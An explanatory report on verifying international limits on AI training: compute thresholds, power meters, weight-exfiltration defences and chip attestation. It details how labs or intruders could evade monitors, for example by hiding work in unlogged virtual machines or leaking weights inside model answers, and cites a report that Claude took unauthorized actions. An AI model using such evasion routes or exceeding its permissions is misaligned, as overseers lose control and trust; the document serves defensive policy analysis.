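The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has published a draft agreement that uses this trade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

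The coalition would locate existing chips and bring them together in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, they would need about five years to complete a run of the banned size, but only 18 days to complete one that requires approval. The rule is therefore much better at preventing banned runs than at catching smaller, unapproved ones.

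Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They would start by determining whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices that could make finer distinctions, so that the chips could do more permitted work with fewer inspections.

Article VII of the draft requires the operator to power off any chips whose use inspectors cannot establish, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off. A lab could therefore keep work completely secret only by not running it. The rule resolves inspectors' doubts without forcing the lab to explain itself, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to accept it for its own computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider the agreement worthwhile because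 they think the race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

### Could an electricity meter replace usage records?

A compute limit would expose fewer secrets if verifiers could measure chip use without reading the lab's records. Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the power cable does not depend on the lab's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated how much such a meter could prove about a lab that was trying to cheat. In simplified form, they start from

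*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*<sub>0</sub>

where *E* is the energy that the meter records, *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the average energy per operation, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the energy used for everything else, such as cooling. The verifier wants to know *C* but sees only *E*. If *r* and *E*<sub>0</sub> were fixed, the answer would be a matter of subtraction and division.

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on how the lab configures the calculation. Kimpson and colleagues measured one type of calculation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, in 60 configurations. The least efficient configuration used about 25 times as much energy per operation as the most efficient. When they held the number format constant, energy per operation still varied by a factor of two. The lab chooses the configuration and an energy meter does not reveal it, so one reading is compatible with many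 different amounts of computing.

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a reading could not rule out, as a fraction of everything the chip could do in the same period. Hidden work is limited by both the energy that the declared work doesn't explain and the chip time it leaves free. The worst-case figure was 1.16, which can exceed 1 because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind the lab declared. This is a deliberately cautious upper bound that a real cheater might not be able to reach, but they also constructed a case that hid at least 0.41.

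The figure fell to 0.059 with the strongest additional checks considered, which included re-running the declared work under known conditions. Re-running the work would normally require the lab's code and data. The meter is therefore precise only when the verifier also has much of the information that the meter was supposed to make unnecessary.

The 10,000 chips in the earlier data centre example could perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days at top speed. If the A100 results applied there, the meter alone might miss up to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and even the strongest checks could still miss about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is several times MIRI's limit. Under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, however, a meter alone would be enough to rule out a violation at that site during those 90 days.

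These figures come from a single chip, and the calculation assumes a perfect meter and a lab that did the work it declared, so a full data centre could give different results. Energy readings may also expose a lab's secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers recovered details of a model's design from a processor's power and energy counters. Meters are better suited to a shutdown, where the verifier only needs to know whether the chips are running.

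### Why might the checks become more intrusive?

Governments have chosen training compute as a proxy for danger because it is easier to measure and because developers used to need more of it to build more capable models. The link between compute and capability is weakening for two reasons.

Algorithms and data keep improving, so a training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues chose a limit only slightly below the compute used for some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. They expect later models trained within the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than models trained with the same compute when they wrote the draft.

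The other is that a finished model can do better if it uses more compute on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> training operations might need only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model used more compute on each answer. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and a now-revoked American executive order set one at 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses after training.

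Countries could respond by lowering the agreement's limit on the size of runs. But smaller runs fit in smaller buildings, which are harder to find from outside, and many more businesses and universities would have to open their records.

If the agreement also covered the use of finished models, inspectors would have to look at computing done for customers. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. The available tools might not catch a cheating state anyway. Of the 20 that Ansari reviewed, 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

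MIRI's draft goes further and restricts research into better algorithms. Inspectors cannot detect a new algorithm by counting chips, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers, and other means. Inspectors would interview the researchers who know the lab's most valuable methods.

Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for deciding which models deserve closer attention. Negotiators could also tighten limits on chips. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off no matter how much algorithms improve, but each further restriction would sacrifice more of AI's benefits.

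### Could a rival government confirm Anthropic's delay?

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said such a pause would need a credible way to show that labs had slowed. Anthropic slowed part of its own work five months later.

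On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions), and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, and that Amodei said it could be later still if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

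Suppose the Chinese government wanted to confirm this. Satellite images would help little, because Anthropic's chips have plenty of other work. The company's current models remain available, and the delay does not cover all of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). The data centres could look just as busy and draw just as much power as they would have during the training run.

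Changes in staffing would be easier to notice. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment. Anthropic had also reassigned staff, including about 150 product engineers, during an earlier pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A foreign intelligence service might learn of such moves from employees or their public profiles. The moves would support Anthropic's account, but a company can reassign 100 people and still start a training run with those who remain.

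To confirm the delay properly, the Chinese government would need a complete list of the chips that Anthropic owns or rents, and records of what ran on them between November and January. It would also need a way to tell pretraining from other large jobs, such as experiments or further training of an existing model. The two governments would have to agree in advance how large an experiment could be before it counted as the start of the new model. Inspectors might then have to examine the code or data of any job near that size.

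Even all this would show only that no such run took place. To establish that Anthropic had delayed one, the Chinese government would also need to see internal plans showing that the company had really intended to start in November. A treaty could avoid that problem by banning pretraining runs above a stated size before a fixed date. Inspectors could then check what the chips did without needing to know the company's plans.

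Somebody inside the company could check much of this without handing the records to a rival. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors meant to have access similar to an employee's. With that access, they could compare the announced delay with the company's plans and job records. The Chinese government would still have to trust the evaluators. It would also want the same assurance about OpenAI, Google and the US government, any of which could train a model while Anthropic waited.

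## Does protecting models from theft help an agreement hold?

A state that has promised not to train a dangerous model could still steal one. Inspectors who count chips and audit training runs would probably miss the theft, because copying a model's weights takes almost no compute. Strong security might therefore help an agreement hold even where secrecy hinders it. This argument has four premises: stolen weights give a covert project a head start, limits on declared models do little while copies circulate, states will more readily admit inspectors to a site built to stop leaks, and the same guarded perimeter can both block theft and record evidence.

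### What could a covert project do with stolen weights?

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. According to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the verification startup Lucid Computing, training a model with 60 trillion weights would occupy about 32,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for three months. A rack of 72 such chips has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, so five racks could hold the finished model at one byte per weight. A thief could therefore run the stolen model on 360 chips, which are far too few to detect reliably in satellite images.

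A covert project could probably get the chips, too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, which expects the two countries to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If that figure applied to the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, about 300,000 would remain untracked. Chips scattered over many small sites would be awkward for training a model but good enough to run a stolen one.

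How much the theft matters depends on the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. But a rival that stole a model able to do AI research by itself could use it at once and erase the leader's advantage. A thief with only a few hundred chips would still progress slowly, because it could not run many copies of the model or many experiments. In an ordinary race the owner might soon pull ahead again, but under a pause it could not do so without breaking its promise to stop advancing.

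Stolen copies also weaken rules on deploying models. Suppose a lab may deploy a model only after it passes a safety test, and the model fails. Inspectors can confirm that the lab hasn't released it, but they can't stop someone who stole a copy from deploying it without the test. Theft matters less if the agreement only requires advance notice of training runs, because that notice is given before there is a model to steal.

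Security cannot prevent copying when a developer publishes a model's weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most known frontier Chinese models as completely open-weight and unprotected, so an agreement that relied on controlling copies would also need a rule about publishing weights.

A government could also order a lab to send its weights to a hidden site. Ordinary security measures are designed for an owner who wants to keep the weights from leaving, but a verifier has to consider that the owner may be the one moving them.

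### Would a secure site be easier to inspect?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can allow more access when inspectors learn little that they could use against it. A site should therefore be easier to open to inspectors if nobody can remove the model weights from it. Lucid Computing's engineers chose their design partly to avoid putting the weights at risk. The main alternative requires equipment that re-runs a lab's work, and Lucid Computing considers it especially hard to set up that equipment so that labs and auditors both trust it to keep the weights safe.

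*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a site built to stop leaks might look like. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that worked with security engineers from frontier labs. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The model weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility and run only software that the lab has tested and signed. Only staff with the highest clearance could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and nobody could work there alone.

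An escorted inspector at a secure site could see a great deal without being able to steal a model, but could still remember a training method. As RAND pointed out in 2026, algorithmic insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND estimates that better algorithms increase effective compute roughly threefold a year, so a remembered method could be valuable. Securing a site makes it safer to let inspectors near the machines, but does much less to make it safe for them to talk to the researchers.

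High security can also obstruct inspectors. The SL5 draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the protected rooms, but Scher and Thiergart's inspection proposal relies on cameras. (Lisa Thiergart is an author of both documents.) Cameras just outside the doors might satisfy both requirements if the site has few doors.

### What could a guarded perimeter record?

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, power and data cables. Guards would search everyone leaving, and maintenance staff would move in groups of five and watch one another. Splitters on the outgoing cable would feed several independent monitors, some built from unusual hardware in case an attacker had tampered with the standard kind.

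A verifier could use nearly all of the proposal, although it was meant to stop thieves. Guards who search for hidden drives can also record every chip that leaves. A monitor that counts outgoing data for the lab can keep the same count for an inspector. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that recording devices on a data centre's external links would add less than 0.01 per cent to the centre's upfront cost. Lucid Computing suggests that two parties who distrust each other could each build their own device and install both on the same cable.

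A perimeter could also help verifiers deal with training runs spread over many sites, which Harack and colleagues expect to become practical. The SL5 draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the data limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues consider this a drawback because it may make training across distant sites infeasible, and they ask for ways around it. A verifier might prefer to keep the restriction, but would also want a log of the drives, since a state could use them to supply a covert project.

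But controls on the data leaving a site reveal little about what happens inside, because a cluster of 50,000 chips could train a forbidden model while sending out hardly any data. Like Scher and Thiergart, Lucid Computing would therefore limit traffic between small groups of chips. Its limit is 125 megabytes a second for each rack of 72 chips. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's frontier models would then take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. The protection is weaker for smaller models. An AI model generated the analysis behind the estimate, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it.

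A bandwidth limit meant to prevent secret training can be far too loose to prevent theft. At 125 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte model off its rack in about four and a half hours.

### How long would an outgoing data limit hold?

Plan A belongs to a larger scenario called AI 2040, which proposes a limit of about 1 megabyte a second on data leaving research data centres. The time a thief needs is

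*time* = *W* / (*r* × *f*)

where *W* is the size of the weights, *r* is the limit, and *f* is the share of outgoing traffic that the thief controls. At 10<sup>6</sup> bytes a second, a two-terabyte model takes 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 23 days, to copy out if the thief uses the whole connection. Other assumptions change the answer a lot:

| Case, with a limit of 1 megabyte a second per site | Time to copy the weights |
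|---|---|
| 2 terabytes, using all the traffic | 23 days |
| 2 terabytes compressed to 0.5, using all the traffic | 6 days |
| 10 terabytes, using all the traffic | 116 days |
| 2 terabytes, using a tenth of the traffic | 230 days |
| 2 terabytes held at ten sites, using all the traffic from each | 2.3 days |

The limit slows a theft but does not reveal it. A thief who used the whole connection would halt the lab's own work and somebody would investigate, but one who used a tenth of it might look like another busy research team and would have the complete model in under eight months. Somebody therefore has to inspect the traffic as well as measure its volume. Inspection is also the only defence at the exit against losses too small for the limit to matter, such as a page describing a training method. A rival can even train an imitation on a model's ordinary answers, a technique called distillation.

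Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat the upload limit as a backstop and add monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic patterns. Redwood Research's post gave about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits would cheaply ensure that a thief had to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful extra defence.

Inspecting traffic creates its own secrecy problem. If the lab reads the contents and shows the verifier only the totals, the lab reveals few secrets, but the verifier has to trust the lab not to smuggle out its own weights. If the verifier reads the contents, it sees the lab's research. The parties would probably need a device that both trust to read the contents.

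The limit also has to leave room for legitimate work. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) guess that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit that let all that text through would also let a thief copy out the weights in a day. In experiments, they compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, which would allow a lower limit, so that the theft would take about ten days. Their figures are rough, and a reader suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for both the model and a data centre's daily output. Anthropic already limits outgoing data as one of its defences.

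AI 2040 avoids the conflict by serving customers from separate data centres, but those centres also hold weights. An intruder there could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. To detect this, a trusted computer can repeat some of the work and check whether the answers match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) found that such checks could greatly slow covert copying. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combined weak evidence from many answers while keeping false alarms rare. It concluded that checking can limit the leak but not stop it, and that small secrets can still get out. Inspectors could use the same checks during a pause on training.

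### Could poor security reassure a rival?

The opposing view is that leaks are a kind of transparency. In *Contain and verify*, Steven Adler, who used to work on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argued that the United States would need confidence that China was no longer building powerful AI, and that methods for confirming this were very understudied. A reader replied that bad security might help, because if both countries leaked or spied enough, neither could easily gain a decisive lead. Each would also lose less by agreeing to formal checks, since its secrecy would already be compromised. The reader admitted that such a balance would not be very stable.

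Coe and Vaynman's model gives this argument some support. In the earlier invented example, no deal was possible when the verifier could get 45 + 50*t* by exploiting what it saw at a site with military secrets. Suppose spies have already learned most of those secrets, so the figure is now 52 + 10*t*. The verifier starts out stronger but gains little more from inspections. The ceiling on access rises from 30 to 80 per cent, which is above the floor of 50, so a deal becomes possible. If the leaks raised the starting figure above 60, however, no level of access would make a deal possible, because the verifier would do better by racing.

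So leaks help an agreement hold only if they reveal a lot about the other side without making the rival much stronger. Stolen weights make the rival much stronger but reveal little. They show that a model exists and what it can do, but not whether its owner is secretly training another. The facts that would reassure a rival, such as the number of chips at a site and the size of each training run, might fill a few megabytes. A lab could send out those facts in seconds under AI 2040's limit while keeping the weights inside.

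Leaks between the United States and China are probably not symmetrical either. American spies gain nothing by stealing weights that Chinese companies publish, while the leading American labs keep theirs private. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) is testimony from a House committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The hearing's title is evidence of how Washington sees the problem, not of how much each country takes, and intelligence agencies do not publish their successes. But a government that considers itself the victim is unlikely to find the leaks reassuring, and published weights would not help it find a secret military project.

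An agreement could not rely on leaks anyway. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as a source of evidence, but say that it is adversarial and hard for third parties to check, and that its effectiveness is unclear. A state that used a stolen document to accuse its rival might have to expose its source, and the rival could call the document a forgery. A covert project would probably also be better guarded than a company with millions of customers.

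Leaving security weaknesses unfixed also creates other risks. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 report that found top AI data centres were vulnerable to cheap sabotage as well as theft. Criminals and states outside the agreement could exploit the same weaknesses.

### Which security measures help a verifier?

The most useful measures bind the owner as well as outsiders and leave a record that the other side can check. Examples include a data limit under joint control and an exit where both sides log every drive and chip. The SL5 rule on signed software could give inspectors a list of every program allowed near the weights, if the lab could not secretly add to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes isolated hardware that reports what code it is running and could prevent even the owner from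 accessing the weights directly. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government develop guidelines for protecting weights and prepare verification measures with China. With measures like those above, weight protection and verification could share much of their equipment.

Encrypting stored weights and vetting staff make theft harder. These measures give a verifier little evidence, but they need not obstruct its work. Refusing to disclose how many chips a site has, or when it trains its models, mainly hides activity rather than preventing theft, because an intruder who has reached the weights can copy them without knowing either fact.

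Shielding that protects model weights can also hide a covert training run. The SL5 draft calls for radio shielding and power conditioning so that spies cannot pick up secrets from a building's stray signals. These measures could also block signals that a rival might have used to judge what the chips were doing. If inspectors may install their own meters inside the shielding, however, the rival would have better evidence than the stray signals provided.

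## How could a chip prove what it ran without revealing the work?

Cameras, seals and power meters gather evidence from outside the chips. A chip can also produce evidence itself, by recording which software it loaded and signing the record. A lab could then use the record to show a rival that it had run a permitted program, while keeping the data the program used private. Such a record might come close to Coe and Vaynman's ideal case, in which inspections reveal only compliance.

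The hardware for this is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what is inside. Phones already use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them to customers who want to keep their data private, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. A cloud customer usually chooses the software and distrusts the machine's owner, but under a treaty the lab might own the machine, write the software and be the party under suspicion.

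### From power-on to a signed report

Several layers of software run beneath any application on a server, including the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into several virtual machines. Whoever controls a lower layer can normally read the memory of those above it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks this access by encrypting memory. The processor generates a key when it starts and keeps it where no software can read it. Data is readable inside the processor, but the processor encrypts it before sending it to the memory chips. The operator can still see which parts of memory a program uses and when.

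Encryption hides the program's data but proves nothing about which program is running. The processor therefore measures the software as it loads, by computing a hash of each component. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The processor combines each new fingerprint with the previous result:

*m*<sub>new</sub> = hash(*m*<sub>old</sub>, hash(component))

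The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. If an operator loads an altered component, the value changes, and loading the correct component afterwards does not restore the original value.

The measurement would be useless if the operator could type in the value the verifier wanted. The chip's manufacturer therefore burns a unique secret key into each processor. The processor uses this key to establish a signing key, which it uses to sign a report containing the measurement. The manufacturer issues certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip. This process is called attestation, and the manufacturer's key is its root of trust.

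To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a random number, which the chip must include in its reply. The verifier then checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the approved software, and that the random number is the one it sent. Without the random number, the operator could send an old report from when the machine was running approved software. The verifier also needs to know whether the chip's built-in software has any newly discovered weaknesses. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that even if every check passes, the strength of the evidence depends on the design of the trusted execution environment (TEE), an up-to-date list of approved measurements, and trust in the manufacturer.

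The lab should release its model weights only after these checks. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this safely. The program inside the TEE creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the signed report. The lab encrypts the weights so that only the matching private key, which stays inside the TEE, can unlock them. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay written during a fellowship at MIRI, Gloria Z (2026) warns that if the lab sent readable weights before checking the report, they would sit for a time in an environment that nobody had confirmed was safe.

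### From one processor to a rack of GPUs

Large AI models run mainly on specialised chips called GPUs. A GPU has its own memory, which a TEE in the main processor does not protect. Nvidia therefore built a similar system into its H100 GPUs, each of which has its own burned-in key and signs its own report. The processor and GPU set up shared session keys to encrypt the data and commands that travel between them. The verifier can then check the processor's and GPU's reports together.

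Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of this system by intercepting messages between its parts, because Nvidia had published few details. A talk and the company's patents differed on which component inside the GPU produces the signed report. Gu and colleagues think security is the same either way, since both components lie inside the protected area. But a government deciding whether to rely on the system would probably want more detail than Nvidia has published.

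The H100 had gaps in its encryption that mattered for large models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that it did not encrypt the GPU's own memory or the fast links between GPUs, so protected data had to take a slower route through the main processor. Nvidia added both kinds of encryption in its next generation, Blackwell. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the connections across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat.

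Frontier training needs many such racks. Nvidia gave a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) on its system for protecting work across several machines, and called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system. A verifier checking thousands of GPUs would also have to make sure none was missing.

### Did the cluster run only approved models?

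Suppose a treaty allows a data centre with 10,000 GPUs to answer users' questions with approved models, but not to train new ones. The lab claims that "this cluster ran only approved models". Drawing on the designs of Schnabl and colleagues and Gloria Z, a check might work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a list of fingerprints for the approved models and for the program that will run them.
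2. Each machine loads the program into a TEE and sends the verifier a signed report covering its processor and GPUs.
3. The verifier compares the report with the list. If they match, the lab releases the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The program computes the fingerprint of the weights and stops if it is not on the list.
5. As it works, the program logs the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the answers, together with the amount of computing used.
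6. The verifier picks log entries at random, and the lab repeats that work in another TEE to show that the results match.

The verifier learns how much work the cluster did and which approved models it ran, but never sees the weights or the users' questions. The logged fingerprints are commitments, so the lab cannot change its account of a job after learning that the verifier has chosen to check it.

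Step 4 is difficult in practice because labs often convert a model's weights to a more compact number format to run it more efficiently, and this changes the fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by doing the conversion inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and compact versions. The verifier can then accept the compact model as a version of an approved one without seeing either model.

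These steps could show that the cluster ran approved models, but they do not yet justify the word "only".

### What have researchers built?

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version of part of this process. Their system lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the lab the questions, which the lab could use to train the model to pass. Both sides send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and releases a single overall result. The TEE also signs a statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. People who later use the model can receive a signed statement that each answer came from the tested model.

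Schnabl and colleagues ran the test on Amazon's cloud with a compact version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Their TEE had no GPU, so it produced only 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, against 202 for a fuller-precision version on an unprotected GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU. The main reason was the missing GPU. An unprotected processor of the same power as the TEE would have cost $2.61, so doing without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the protection then roughly doubled it.

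*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) added a GPU and extended the idea to training. Training data is often too large for a TEE's memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the operator controls. The operator could swap some of the data after training starts, so a single fingerprint taken at the start would not be enough. The training software also reads the records in random order, so if the TEE combined their fingerprints in the usual way, the result would be different each time.

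Their solution is to fingerprint each record as the TEE reads it, and then multiply the fingerprints:

*F* = *h*(*d*<sub>1</sub>, 1) × *h*(*d*<sub>2</sub>, 2) × … × *h*(*d*<sub>n</sub>, *n*)

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the record at position *i*, and *h* turns the record and its position into a large number. The calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, so *F* does not keep growing. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so reading the records in random order does not change *F*. If the operator replaces a record or moves it to another position, *F* changes. The final signed report contains fingerprints of the data, the model's design, the training settings and the finished weights. A verifier could use it to check that a model came from the training run the lab declared.

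In a test on one H100, training the small model GPT-2 took 425 minutes with these checks and 401 without them. Answering one question with Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because the TEE first had to fingerprint the whole model. It only had to do this once, so a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. The times with and without the checks both come from machines already using a TEE, so they leave out any slowdown from the TEE itself.

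Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with a formal proof tool and confirmed that an operator could not forge a report undetected if the hardware works as intended. They did not test training across many machines. In principle, each machine could report on its own share of the data, and the verifier could multiply the results to get a fingerprint of the whole dataset. But how to handle an operator who cheats on some of the machines needs more research.

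### How much slower is a protected cluster?

Labs would resist a system that wasted much of their computing power. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this loss on a machine with eight B200 GPUs by running the same work with and without confidential computing.

| Work | Performance cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Answering users on one GPU, with standard software | 34 to 39 per cent |
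| Answering users on one GPU, with improved software | Under 1 per cent |
| Answering users on four GPUs, with improved software | About 1.5 per cent |
| Answering users on eight GPUs, with improved software | About 3 per cent |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13 per cent |

The protection slowed communication between chips but barely affected the GPUs' arithmetic. Sending one command to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. One standard program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating an answer, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.5. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

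Encrypting traffic between GPUs slowed the links by 10 to 18 per cent, and software cannot remove this overhead. Training is affected more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. With one compact number format, the training overhead reached 24 per cent. When a model is answering users, the overhead also depends on the type of request. With eight GPUs, it rose to about 14 per cent when answers were short.

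If a 13 per cent slowdown applied to a whole cluster, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. The true figure could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which has to go through the main processors when the protection blocks the direct route from a GPU's memory to the network. When a model is answering users, though, performance is no longer a good reason to reject TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues had expected a version of their system with protected GPUs to have perhaps a fivefold overhead.

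### What can outsiders confirm today?

Gloria Z describes AI products from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that already use attestation. The user's device checks a signed report before sending private data, which lets the companies show that they cannot read it. Gloria Z hopes that this commercial demand will fund much of the technology a treaty would need, but acknowledges that a company gains little from securing its product against a hostile government.

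Most AI companies give outsiders no way to confirm which model is answering them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Seven published numerical results from safety tests, but none published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in use was the one the company had tested.

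Names and version numbers are not enough to identify a model. All nine companies used version labels, but only Anthropic named the exact version tested in its safety documents. Some of the results in those documents came from other internal versions. OpenAI did not state in its 40-page report on GPT-5 which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. An outsider might try to detect such changes by testing the model repeatedly, but six of the nine companies had terms that restricted or could discourage such testing.

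A government could demand more than these companies publish, so the study does not show that verification is impossible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so linking a test to an exact version is practical. But the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Attestation would add a chip's signature as evidence of which version ran.

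### How ready is the hardware for a treaty?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI. The ratings rest on one author's reading of published research, so secret government projects might be further ahead. They include several that could help check the claim about approved models:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Available now |
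| Monitoring a site's power use to detect large clusters | Available now |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
| Remote attestation with existing commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that a hostile state could not defeat | Needs research and development |
| Using TEEs to attest what AI chips are doing | Needs research and development |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development |
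| Proving how a lab trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically | Speculative |

The methods a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

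TEEs received their low rating partly because protected GPUs could not yet work together. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight linked GPUs weaken that objection for a single machine, but not for a cluster of thousands. Ansari also worried that a state might physically attack its own chips, a danger that commercial TEE designs largely don't account for.

### What else did the machines do?

Even if every chip works perfectly, a signed report covers only one environment. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same server and run a forbidden model there without keeping a log. TEEs are designed to protect a lab's secrets by hiding their contents from other software, so the approved program would not detect the violation.

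Gloria Z shows why even a small gap matters. Ten thousand GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can together perform 10<sup>19</sup>. If the lab hides 1 per cent of this, it has 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for secret work. At that rate, the lab would reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in

10<sup>24</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

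This assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take about 290 days. Reaching MIRI's approval threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would take only 28 hours at full speed. But if a treaty set its limit at 10<sup>27</sup>, the hidden share would need more than 300 years to reach it.

In a year, the cluster could perform about 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3 per cent of that capacity, including idle time. The strongest power-meter checks that Kimpson and colleagues studied could miss about 6 per cent on a single chip.

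Requiring a report from every GPU would help, provided the verifier knew about every GPU. But each report describes the machine only at the time it is made. Gu and colleagues assume that an operator can disconnect a GPU from one virtual machine and assign it to another, so a GPU might run an approved program when the verifier asks for a report and a forbidden one an hour later. The verifier would also have to account for what each chip ran between reports.

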